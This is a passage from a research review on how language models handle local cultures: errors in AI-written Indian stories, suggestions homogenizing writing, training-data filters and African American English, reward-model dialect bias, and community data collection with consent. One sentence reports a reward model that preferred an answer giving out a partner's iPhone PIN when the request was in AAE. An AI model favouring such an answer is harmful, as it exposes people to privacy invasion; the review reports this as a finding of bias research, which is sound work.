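| Oversimplification | Floor art at a Kolkata wedding goes by the general name *rangoli* instead of the local *alpana* |
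| Factual error | A boy rides into a desert at the edge of Jodhpur, where there is none |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt has the title *Phuphaji*, which belongs to an uncle |
| Logical error | The priest at a Hindu temple is Father Thomas |

Participants were bothered that the stories relied on the things outsiders notice. One said, "I would say the writer is not from India." The clichés were often accurate. People in South India do drink filter coffee, for example, though one participant pointed out that many prefer tea.

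Bhagat and colleagues then recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each read five stories set in a place they knew well, in English or in one of 13 other languages, and marked the errors by category. Six models had written the 540 stories. The annotators marked 2,925 passages, about 5.4 per story, and found at least one error in 88% of the stories. Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more errors than those in English, and stories in lower-resource languages such as Odia and Sindhi had more than three times as many. Much of the increase came from mistakes in the language itself. Stories set in the smallest places had somewhat more errors than those set in big cities.

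Error counts alone can mislead, because a story with fewer cultural details has fewer chances to get them wrong. Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story (3.5, against 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), but it also mentioned only 46 culturally specific items per story, while Gemini mentioned 87. Llama got 8.6% of those items wrong, and Gemini got 4.5% wrong. Annotators also found Gemini's stories more relatable, rating them 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for Llama's.

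The models could often correctly answer questions about details they had gotten wrong in their stories. The researchers turned the errors into 1,683 questions, such as which traditional Odia dish people do not usually serve at a wedding feast. On average, the models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages. Each model generally did about as well on questions based on its own errors. This gap between answering questions and writing stories resembles the one with taarof, where models used a norm much less in English than in Persian. It may be harder to use a fact in a story than to recall it when asked about it directly.

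The study included no stories by Indian authors, so it is unclear how many errors the same annotators would have found in one. A novelist from Delhi would probably make occasional errors in a story set in a small town in Odisha. Only one reader annotated each story, because it was hard to find several people who knew the same small town.

A bigger limitation for testing narrative norms is that the prompts supplied the plots. One prompt asked for a story about a teenager who feels disconnected from their cultural roots until a school project about a hero changes something. This is close to the story of lost and recovered tradition that Rettberg and Wigers kept finding. Annotators could correct details such as the dishes and jewelry, but nobody asked them whether a storyteller from their town would tell that story at all.

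### The same proverb, a different plot

A change of plot is not always a sign of holistic localization. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four open models, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and Phi-3, generate roughly 13,000 short stories from 414 proverbs. They paired each story based on an original English or Arabic proverb with a story based on that proverb's counterpart in another language, using 15 languages in total.

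Stories written from versions of a proverb in different languages usually shared a lesson but often had different characters and events. From the Arabic proverb about dogs that bark while the caravan moves on, a model wrote about Ahmed, whose caravan gets through a hard desert journey with the help of an unexpected companion. The story from the German version is about a romance writer who keeps working despite distractions. The lesson in both is persistence. "More haste, less speed" led to a story about someone who rushes to a job interview and fails, while the story from a translation is about a café worker who succeeds by staying calm.

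Nothing about the romance writer is particularly German. The desert journey may suit the Arabic proverb better, but it may also have come straight from the word "caravan". Stories in Roadville usually described a transgression, so a listener there would notice that the café worker's story has none, although its moral is the same. A program that checked only whether the moral was preserved would not distinguish between the two versions.

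Alshaalan and colleagues report that the person who drives the action changed in 96% of 500 pairs of stories, and that power shifted between characters in 69%. These figures don't show how common such changes were overall, because the researchers chose the 500 pairs partly for having them. Some of the differences may also be ordinary variation from one attempt to the next. Giving a model the same proverb twice in the same language would show how much its stories vary anyway.

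They also found that the four models' stories were close in meaning, with similarities between 0.78 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical. The models worked from the same proverbs, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection about shared prompts applies here too. No speakers of the 15 languages judged whether the stories seemed authentic, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

### When members write with a model's help

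A model can change how a community tells a story without writing all of it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote three short texts in English about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Participants were randomly assigned to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o for finishing their sentences.

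The researchers measured how similar the Indian and American texts were in meaning and style. The average similarity was 0.48 when people wrote alone and 0.54 when both groups had suggestions. To see which group moved more toward the other, they compared texts by assisted Indians with texts by unassisted Americans, and texts by assisted Americans with texts by unassisted Indians. Suggestions moved the Indians' writing toward the Americans' natural style (an effect size of 0.22) more than they moved the Americans' writing toward the Indians' (0.12).

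Both effects are small, and the difference may arise simply because suggestions supplied more of the Indians' text (53%) than of the Americans' (42%). The statistical tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they come from 118 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The leave requests are more informative because they don't mention dishes or festivals. A classifier could tell Indian from American requests 82.9% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, but only 60% of the time when they had them, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to be the reason, since suggestions reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups, and the reduction was statistically significant only for the Americans. However, each person wrote only one request, so the classifier had little data to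 learn from.

The festival texts come closest to storytelling, since people described what their families do. One participant who wrote alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and setting off firecrackers. Another, who accepted suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but the model supplied phrases about family gatherings, joyous celebrations and warmth, which would fit almost any holiday. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, and its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without, though with numbers that small the difference could be due to chance.

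A generated story with a village festival in it is easy to reject as a whole. But someone writing down her grandmother's stories with an AI that suggests text as she types would have to notice and reject each suggestion, usually in under a second. She might accept some of them and still believe the text is entirely her own.

### Detailed prompts and newer models

Most of these experiments used short prompts, and Bhatt and colleagues left more detailed ones to later work. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) describes a method that adds cultural knowledge to the prompt, using chains of linked statements about a culture's everyday practices. The method generally improved annotators' ratings of cultural relevance, fluency and coherence for stories in English, except for Indonesian stories by Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied more for stories in the cultures' own languages. A templated story with well-chosen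 customs could score well on all three measures, so the higher ratings don't show that the plots became less generic.

Asking models for variety produced mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made models' answers more diverse. Thennal and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible. A model's stories then resembled each other less, but they remained much closer to other models' stories than to people's. Adding more randomness to the choice of words barely affected preference-tuned models. More varied stories may also still be inappropriate for a community, for example if a model avoids the village festival by setting every story about a Norwegian heroine in space.

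There is some reason to think that prompts about narrative would do more. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Payam, 2026) compared 51,240 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 213 features such as the order of events and how the conflict ends. Stories by two different models were about 41% closer when the models had the same prompt than when they had different prompts on similar subjects. Payam describes this as convergence between models relative to that baseline and does not claim that it is a tendency independent of the prompt. The figure hardly changed when he left out the features most closely related to each prompt, but this removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt, so it could not have changed much. The simplest reading is that a story's structure depends heavily on the details of the prompt, which is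 encouraging for a community that can say what it wants.

Writing tools can bring their own structure to a story. *Fabula* (2026) describes a tool, built with writers, that keeps long texts coherent by planning a story as scenes and dividing the scenes into smaller units called beats. The developers admit that this scheme has a Western bias. To limit it, they don't enforce a particular plot grammar or put Western examples in the prompts, but they still regard culturally situated stories as a challenge. A Trackton story, which goes on for as long as the audience enjoys it, would be hard to plan in scenes and beats.

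Newer models seem to get more of the details right, judging by Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in India. But the plots of stories written by early 2026 models were still more alike than the plots of stories written by people. None of these studies gave a recent model a description of one community's narrative norms and then checked whether the model followed them.

A tester can check stories against a community's narrative norms if someone has written those norms down. Colby and colleagues checked their grammar of Arctic folktales against new tales from the same people, and a tester could check generated tales the same way. She would generate one set with a prompt that names only the people and the genre, and another with a prompt that sets out the grammar. She would then mark the events in each tale and count how many break the rules. She would need to do the same with real tales that Colby hadn't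 used, since human storytellers break rules too, and with tales from elsewhere, in case the rules are so loose that almost any adventure passes.

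## Tracing the gaps to training data

A test like this can show that a model breaks a community's storytelling rules, but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Gathering more tales won't help much if the model has already learned them but post-training has taught it to write something else, and a better prompt won't bring out an idiom that never appeared in the training text.

Four explanations cover most gaps. Perhaps nobody wrote the material down where developers could collect it, or developers collected it and then filtered it out. It may have stayed in the training text but occurred too rarely for the model to learn it. Or the model may have learned it, but something keeps it from appearing, such as later training or a prompt in English.

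| What a team finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model does better when the prompt names the community or uses its language | It learned the material but doesn't use it by default |
| The pretrained version does better than the assistant built from it | Post-training suppressed the material |
| Neither version manages it, and the training text has few examples | The material was too rare |
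| The raw web collection contains it, but the cleaned training set doesn't | A filter removed it |
| Members know it well, but even the raw collection lacks it | Nobody wrote it down in public |

More than one row can apply to the same failure. The last three also require access to the training text, which most companies keep private. A team that uses a closed model can only examine open collections and assume that the company's data is similar.

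### Knowledge that a prompt can bring out

Changing the prompt is the easiest test. Persian scenarios, for example, nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's taarof score. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange", as an American might. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual color there.

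In tests of seven models in several languages, including Turkish and Bengali, English questions that began "I live in", followed by the country, usually produced more locally appropriate answers than the same questions in the local language with no country named. The difference was mostly above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for a small multilingual model in Bengali. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish, removed much of the difference. With taarof, changing the language helped more than naming the country, so a team should try both cues before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge.

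Naming the country may still produce poor results. It made the models' short stories more alike, and a judge model found them more stereotypical.

A low score in a community's language can also come from a weak command of the language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate this from missing cultural knowledge. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and in 13 other languages. Some questions concerned local culture and others were culturally neutral. They then calculated

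KnowledgeGap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, neutral questions).

Each term is an estimate of the model's ability on a log-odds scale, adjusted for question difficulty. In Telugu and Nepali, models scored 1.22 lower than in English on neutral questions but only 0.27 lower on cultural ones, so the gap was +0.95. The gap was positive for 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weak language skills often hide a model's local knowledge.

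Translation may explain part of this result. The neutral questions come from a test first written in English, while the cultural ones were written in the local language and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. Translation errors would lower the local-language score on neutral questions and the English score on cultural ones, and both would increase the gap. Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions, which should limit the problem. The questions test facts, so the result may not extend to conversational or narrative norms.

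For idioms, a team can compare what a model has memorized with what it can work out from the prompt. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) found that models had memorized more idioms in English, German and Chinese than in Korean, Arabic and Turkish, and that they generally understood the memorized ones better. Almheiri and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the prompt showed the idiom in use and gave its meaning in English. Proprietary models were then almost perfect, even in low-resource languages. The task is easy because the prompt nearly supplies the answer, but the result suggests that when such a model fails on a Yoruba idiom, it is more likely to lack the meaning than the ability to apply it.

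### Too rare to learn

To show that something is rare in the training text, researchers have to search it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* for OLMo-7B, whose developers published its training data. The researchers had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same with sentences about clothing.

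For every food or garment in the answers, they looked for documents that mentioned it near the culture's name. A document usually counted as evidence only if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all the others combined. They then calculated, for example, what share of the documents mentioning miso soup counted as evidence for Japan. If Japan's share was much higher than the shares for the other cultures for which the model had produced miso soup, they treated the link as memorized.

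By this method, the model had memorized 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes. Cultures that appeared more often in the training data had more memorized items, and some rare cultures had none. For these, the model used items common everywhere, such as T-shirts, or items from a better-known culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbor. The village festival that appears in stories for so many countries may be a similar substitute, though nobody has traced it this way.

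The method suits foods because their names are distinctive. It would work for some proverbs, but a search for Roadville's "put it up" would find millions of pages about shelves, posters and tents. Someone would have to read a sample to estimate how many use the phrase in Roadville's sense. A plot has no fixed wording to search for.

*FineWeb-CLaR*, a much larger audit, maps web content by region and topic. In it, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) labeled 30.9 billion documents from two open pretraining collections, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They used web addresses to infer regions and could do so for 25.6% of documents. They also sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of 5,954 language-region pairs and sorted them by topic. They then matched the topics to 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, values and communicative goals, and sorted 277 cultural benchmarks into the same categories.

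For large regions, every combination of region and category had at least 50 documents, but 21% of these combinations had no benchmark, including 11 of the 14 categories for the Caribbean and 10 for Central America. So in many places the immediate gap is in testing. However, 50 documents is a low threshold, and coverage is worse for smaller units. Chichewa in Malawi, for example, had only 546 documents, and none of the 14 categories had either enough text or a benchmark.

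The category labels are too unreliable to settle a particular case. Two people who each labeled 100 topics agreed only a little more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the automatic labels matched their agreed answer 22% of the time. Coverage can also depend on a few websites. In 34% of the pairings, a single site supplied more than half of the documents, and some of those sites are machine-translated content farms.

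An earlier version of the audit found no usable text for the Caribbean. The researchers had sampled only about a fiftieth of the English text, and the gap disappeared when they restored the rest. A team that finds nothing in a sample should therefore search the full collection before concluding that it lacks the community's speech.

### Filters and imitations of AAE

Before training on web text, developers use programs to remove pages that are in the wrong language, offensive or apparently badly written. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined how this filtering affects African American English (AAE) in *Data Caricatures*. They used a classifier to find AAE in 12 open pretraining collections, where it made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the figure was 0.0009%.

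One collection, C4, exists both with and without its block list, which removes any page containing a listed word. The list reduced C4 from about 395 million documents to 365 million, and reduced the number the classifier labeled as AAE from 447,032 to 280,604. It therefore removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labeled AAE. It also made sentences that leave out "is" or "are" much less common relative to other grammatical features.

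Newer filters use language models and other classifiers instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web pages in African American English (AAE) and in the English associated with White Americans, and 13 were more likely to remove the pages in AAE.

These counts are rough. Three native speakers of AAE checked 1,054 of the documents and saw AAE features in only 23% of those where the classifier's confidence was at least 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier was built for tweets, so it probably missed some real AAE as well.

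The AAE text left after filtering was often a poor model of how people talk. At least 12% of the AAE documents in the filtered C4 shared long strings of words with hip-hop lyrics. Annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be by a person, and others came from companies advertising in imitation AAE, with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below."

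Searching for missing text won't reveal the problem of imitation. A model trained on advertisements like this one could learn an exaggerated AAE, which might explain some of the overuse of "ain't" that Dunlap and McCoy found. This is still a guess, because nobody has retrained a model without the imitations to see whether the exaggeration goes away.

Ordinary conversation seems to be missing mainly because transcripts of it are scarce online, rather than because filters remove it. When Deas and colleagues compared kinds of AAE, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep CORAAL interviews than text from the other sources.

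### The Culture Funnel

Models learn from more than pretraining text. In *The Culture Funnel*, a study from Cohere's research lab, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue that cultural content shrinks from pretraining to the later stages of training. They used Command-A, one of the company's language models, to label 5.6 million examples from ten datasets. Command-A gave each example a culture tag, which states its cultural content, and tags for features such as subject, place and language. An example counted as cultural if it involved things like customs, values, stereotypes or locally specific names.

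| Dataset | Purpose | Examples tagged | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 62,000 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Supervised fine-tuning, with prompts by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| ShareLM | Conversations that users had with AI | 2.91 million | 23.9% |

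The decline isn't steady. Sahu and colleagues describe preference data as less cultural than instruction data, but their own figures show the reverse.

The drop after pretraining is also hard to interpret because the researchers ran the tagger on whole documents from CulturaX but only on the prompts from the later datasets. A long web page is much more likely to mention a place or a holiday than a one-line request is. The CulturaX sample also contained 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, so English had a much smaller share than in the full collection. If English pages are less often cultural, this raised the 65%. But the researchers also left programming and tool-use data out of the instruction set, which made the drop look smaller.

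Much of the 53-point drop in cultural share from CulturaX to Dolci comes from a difference in subjects. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci examples and almost none of CulturaX. If Dolci's prompts had been as cultural as CulturaX pages on the same subjects, about 35% of them would have counted as cultural, so the difference in subjects accounts for 30 points by this calculation. Applying Dolci's rates to CulturaX's mix of subjects instead gives only 14. The rest of the drop is within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the cultural share falls from 88% to 49%. Tagging only the prompts could have exaggerated this within-subject drop.

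The comparison with Aya and ShareLM is more convincing because the tagger saw only prompts there too. Aya's 68% shows that a large share of prompts can be cultural when people from many places write them. ShareLM's user conversations were cultural about twice as often as Dolci's instruction data. A developer who relied on Dolci would train an assistant on a smaller share of cultural requests than it is likely to receive.

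The tags are uncertain. For culture tags, agreement between Command-A and the majority of three human annotators ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, and was 0.27 in English. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators didn't agree much better with one another. Some disagreements were probably about which kind of culture an example contained, which wouldn't affect the shares in the table. Agreement about places was much higher, mostly above 0.8.

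As the researchers added languages to a dataset, the number of countries it covered kept rising, but the share of cultural examples soon leveled off. Translated mathematics problems add a language but no cultural content. A new language can also add examples that are mostly about one country. In CulturaX, 74% of the cultural Portuguese examples with a known location were about Brazil and 11% were about Portugal.

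The audit has a more basic limit for conversational style and storytelling because its tags record only what a text is about. The tagger was instructed not to count a prompt as cultural merely because of its language, and it processed prompts without their answers. "Write a bedtime story about a lost dog" would probably be tagged as having no culture. But if the answer used for training opens with the setting and the main character and ends with a lesson, it teaches the model one community's idea of a story. By contrast, 95% of translation requests counted as cultural, including one to put a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese.

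The word "funnel" can also mislead, because later training doesn't remove documents from the pretraining collection, and a model trained on billions of them may retain much of what it learned. Sahu and colleagues trained small models to test whether culture tags helped, but they acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural knowledge a model loses in post-training.

### What post-training rewards

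To find out whether post-training causes the gaps, a team can compare an assistant with the pretrained model it came from. The team might give both models the same story opening to continue, so that they start from the same style. This works only if the developer has released both models.

Such comparisons often favor the pretrained version. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a pretrained Llama 3.1 came closest overall to human writing style in English. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that pretrained models predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, though the average differences were small and the study wasn't about culture. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) found that when models refused to answer sensitive questions from surveys in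 the Middle East and North Africa, their internal estimates were often closer to local opinion than the answers they did give.

Post-training affects different models in different ways. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how strongly models favor a culture's norms over a person's own preferences. Instruction training made DeepSeek and Mistral models follow the norms more, but made a Llama model more likely to allow personal preferences. A team therefore has to test its own model to find out how post-training changed it.

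Preference tuning is a likely cause of the gaps in stories. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of how post-training narrows fiction, cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. If that also holds for national stories, adding Norwegian novels to the pretraining collection would do little to remove recurring details such as the name Freya and whispering pines.

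Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, a program that learns to score answers from people's choices. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects*, using 1,843 prompts that each had a better and a worse answer. They used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE). On the AAE versions, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but preferred an answer that gave the PIN when the question was in AAE.

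All 17 also scored standard English answers above their AAE versions, even when the prompt was in AAE. Effect sizes for AAE prompts ranged from 0.34 to 0.85, a much stronger pattern than the loss of accuracy. A language model trained on such scores would learn to answer AAE in standard English, as Kou and colleagues found chatbots do.

The rules may have produced awkward AAE, though, and the reward models could have been penalizing the awkwardness. In an earlier check, AAE speakers rated text converted by the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues instead used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six reward models favored standard English, nine favored AAE and two showed no clear preference. That test is also limited, because most of the texts were tweets with no prompt.

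A later study found weaker and less consistent effects. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in AAE and standard English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight had a significant preference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, they favored standard English for problems about algorithms and AAE for planning. All the effects were small. Because only the dialect of the question changed, the study doesn't test whether reward models score answers lower when they are in AAE, which was Mire and colleagues' most worrying result.

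Yang also found that, before any post-training, nine pretrained models were all worse at predicting the AAE version of a problem than the standard English version. On average, they gave each correct next piece of text roughly 43% less probability in AAE. One possible reason is that tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces for the model, split unfamiliar spellings such as "buildin'" into more parts. But when Yang made instruction-tuned models read the problems one character at a time, the accuracy gap between AAE and standard English didn't consistently shrink.

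The gaps in models' AAE seem to have several causes. The training text contains little AAE, and pretrained models predict it less well. But OLMo-2-7B used far more AAE on request than by default, so it had learned much more than it normally produced. Better data and different scoring would address different parts of the problem. No study has changed one of them, retrained the model and measured how much its AAE improved.

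### What text leaves out

Even an unfiltered collection would lack most of what happens when someone tells a story aloud. A written version of Lem's chant about the church omits his tone, the bell that prompted him, and anything his listeners did in reply.

In Trackton, a storyteller might add another episode because someone laughed, or stop because people had turned away. If the transcript leaves out the audience, a model has long and short stories to learn from but nothing that explains the difference in length. Similarly, if a teller points at a house instead of naming it and the transcript leaves out the gesture, the model has no record of which house the teller meant.

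Transcribers can add notes for laughter and gestures, but these notes can make real speech look odd, as they may have in Sandoval and colleagues' study. Recordings preserve more, but even a good video shows only one occasion. Roadville's rule against uninvited stories would appear in it mainly as people not telling stories. Al Ghussin and colleagues also warn that their categories can't capture tacit knowledge or the norms of interaction.

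Communities keep some knowledge out of public text on purpose. Many Navajo families tell Coyote stories only in winter, and some Aboriginal Australian communities reserve certain stories for initiated men or women. A web audit would count such a story as a gap if it were missing, although it may be missing because people have kept the rule.

A story's presence online doesn't prove that the community agreed to share it, since outside collectors have published stories they had no right to pass on. A model could also retell a story word for word and still break the community's norms by telling it in July when it is meant only for winter. When a search finds nothing, the material may be unwritten or private. Only community members can say which, and they may reasonably decline to describe what is missing.

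## Collecting data with the community

If community members want a model to learn what it is missing, somebody has to collect the material with them. The result is community-grounded data, which means that the collectors and members together decide its content, labels and terms of use. Members need to know the terms before they contribute, because a woman who hears about the license only after telling her stories can no longer choose which ones to tell.

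Aya is the largest of four projects that have published useful accounts of their methods. In *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) describe how volunteers wrote or edited 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents SCALE, a Google collection that came mostly from an online database and a language model. In nine countries, the researchers also asked local people about food, clothing and festivals, which added about 200 items per topic that the other methods had missed.

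*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) explains how Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, builds speech recognition for the Māori language. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest of the four projects, CAB-Igbo, a set of 296 questions about Igbo life in Nigeria. None of these projects was designed to document how people converse or tell stories, so the advice below on conversation and storytelling is partly inference.

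### Purpose and decision rights

A team and a community first have to agree on what the data is for and who can stop the project. Aya's organizers used one platform, one set of tasks and one open license for every language, and let volunteers decide what to write. This let them cover many languages within a year, but speakers of any one language could not easily set their own terms.

At Te Hiku Media, language specialists can block the release of a finished model. In the station's home region, many native speakers pronounce the "wh" in *whakarongo* ("to listen") as "h", though the spelling stays the same. One new model made fewer errors overall than its predecessor but transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as "haka mua", which means nothing. The specialists refused to release it until the engineers had fixed this. They were willing to accept its confusion of two tense markers because the resulting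 sentences were still grammatical. A team that considered only the error rate would have released the model despite its mistakes with the local pronunciation.

A veto delays releases, and it must be held by people whose judgment the community accepts. Te Hiku Media already answers to five local tribes, but a project with AAE speakers would have to appoint a panel and put its powers in writing.

Communities can also choose whether to begin with a goal or with an audit of what already exists. In July 2026 the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a multilingual internet, released a planning framework called the Minimum Viable Dataset (MVD). CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* describes a process in which communities assess how well AI represents their language and then decide what to do next. The working group had discussed the opposite order. In *MVD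 Progression Roadmap*, a draft circulated by Vergnolle (2026), a member proposed that communities first choose a target: making the language searchable, building tools such as translation, or generating text. Each target had its own minimum requirements for data and governance.

An audit shows what is realistic, but it takes time and assumes that the community wants something from AI. Starting with the community's goal seems better, because a community that only wants a model to understand its idioms can skip most of the work on storytelling. Members may also want to discuss harms that a developer wouldn't raise. The First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), an Indigenous-led organization in British Columbia, warns that demand for electricity can cause Indigenous people to lose land, as with hydroelectric dams in Quebec.

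### Choosing contributors

An open call brings in many people quickly, but only those with the time and interest to respond. About 68% of Aya's registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. One person wrote all the Zulu examples, another wrote all the Sindhi ones, and in each of 12 languages the five most active contributors wrote everything. One careful person may be enough for a question about a capital city, but a model trained on one person's idioms would learn that person's favorite sayings as if the whole community used them.

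The alternative is to recruit people to fill particular places. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Te Hiku Media first explained its plans to elders, won their support and recorded them. It then needed more voices, including children and language learners, so it ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of speech. The elders' backing may have helped the campaign grow so fast, although nobody tested this.

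Which speakers to record depends on the purpose. To create a voice for learners to imitate, Te Hiku Media's specialists pick recordings of admired native speakers. To transcribe everyone's speech, they balance age, gender, tribe, and native and second-language speakers. A storytelling tool might need both the community's best storytellers, who know the art, and ordinary members, who know which stories people still tell.

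Regional variation needs the same attention. Uzor and colleagues covered two Igbo states: Imo, whose speech is close to the standard variety, and Ebonyi, whose dialect is poorly represented online. However, they wrote the questions in standard Igbo, and a linguist checked every line against a high standard of the language. That suits a test of cultural knowledge, but in a collection of idioms the same check could remove the local wording that the team wanted to record.

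A small project could recruit 12 people from three age groups and two regions, with one recognized good speaker and one ordinary speaker from each combination. This sample is large enough to notice that generations differ over an expression, but too small to measure by how much.

### Asking for idioms

A contributor can explain an idiom in a sentence, but a model that is to use it needs more. Uzor and colleagues include the Igbo proverb "E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke", which affirms that people share resources first within the extended family and then within the nuclear family. A useful entry would cover four things:

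- Meaning: what the proverb advises, in the contributor's own words.
- Speaker: who says it to whom. Could a younger brother say it to the head of the family?
- Occasion: when the contributor last heard it, and what had just happened.
- A wrong use: a scene in which the meaning fits but a member still wouldn't say it, perhaps because it would sound like an accusation.

The last item, an example of wrong use, is the easiest to get wrong because it can be confused with a wrong meaning. One of the false answers in CAB-Igbo, for example, treats the proverb as a call to divide everything into equal individual portions. This wrong meaning tests whether a model understands the proverb, while an example of wrong use tests whether it can recognize when not to use the proverb.

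Collectors can start from a dictionary or from contributors' memories. A dictionary quickly provides a long list, including sayings that nobody would happen to recall, but it also includes some that are no longer used, as the dictionaries behind the Vietnamese test VIVID did. Asking people what they heard this week yields expressions still in use, along with the situations in which people say them. A team could begin with what contributors remember, then read out a dictionary list and add only the sayings they recognize.

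### Asking for conversations

A team can collect conversation through role-play or by recording real conversations. Role-play lets the team keep the scene the same and change one thing at a time. For example, two people can act out an offer of tea as coworkers, and then as an employee and a boss. But people may perform the manners they think they should have. Native Persian speakers in the taarof study didn't always follow textbook etiquette, but they might if they were acting out a scene and wanted to represent their culture well.

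Recordings of natural conversation show how people behave when they aren't playing a part, including when they stay silent. But rare situations may never come up, and everyone present has to agree to the recording, including a neighbor who drops in. Recordings also take much longer to transcribe than role-play. Role-play is therefore more practical for comparing situations, with a smaller set of recordings to check how often people really behave as they do in the role-plays.

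In either case, the instructions shouldn't name the norm. A request to "show us how you refuse politely" will produce a refusal. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers, found that researchers who study language use in context often collect interactions from the public, partly to avoid explicit cultural cues that would give the answer away. Collectors can ask participants afterward why they answered as they did.

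### Asking for stories

A storyteller recorded alone has no listeners to laugh, interrupt or turn away, so the collector should record the teller with the people who would normally be there. The collector should also note who asked for the story, what the listeners did and where the teller changed course. Reading phrases aloud, as people did in the Māori campaign, can't capture this interaction, and the campaign's 200,000 phrases averaged only about five seconds each.

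The team then has to decide whether to keep one good version of each story or several. A single version is cheaper and gives the community something it can be proud of, but it doesn't show which parts belong to the story and which to the teller. Recording the same person telling the story to children and to adults shows what changes with the audience, and adding a second teller shows what both members treat as fixed. Three or four versions each of 20 stories would probably teach a model more about narrative norms than 70 stories told once each, though no study has compared the two.

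Some stories need permission from people who aren't present. A good collection of Roadville's true stories, for example, would also be a record of the neighbors' misdeeds. Changing the names wouldn't help much in a mill village, and changing the events would turn the story into what Roadville called a lie. The team might have to keep such stories for testing inside the community and never publish them.

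### Recording context and permission

Collectors should ask for separate permission to use each item for testing, training and publication, and record the answers with the item. A single broad permission is convenient and spares people a long form, but someone who is glad to help test a model may not want her voice to train one.

Conditions are harder to handle. A collector can write "only in winter" beside a recording of a Coyote story, but the note won't stop a model trained on the recording from telling the story in other seasons. Unless the developer can enforce the condition, it is safest to assume that nobody may train on the item. Leoni and colleagues keep restricted knowledge out of training data and share it only with those entitled to it.

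More than one person may also need to consent. In The Spinoff, an interviewee named Shedlock describes individual ownership of data as a Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea, since information about a family or tribe belongs to many people. A story that several families share needs more than one individual's signature, but that signature is still necessary because a tribe's approval doesn't oblige anyone to speak.

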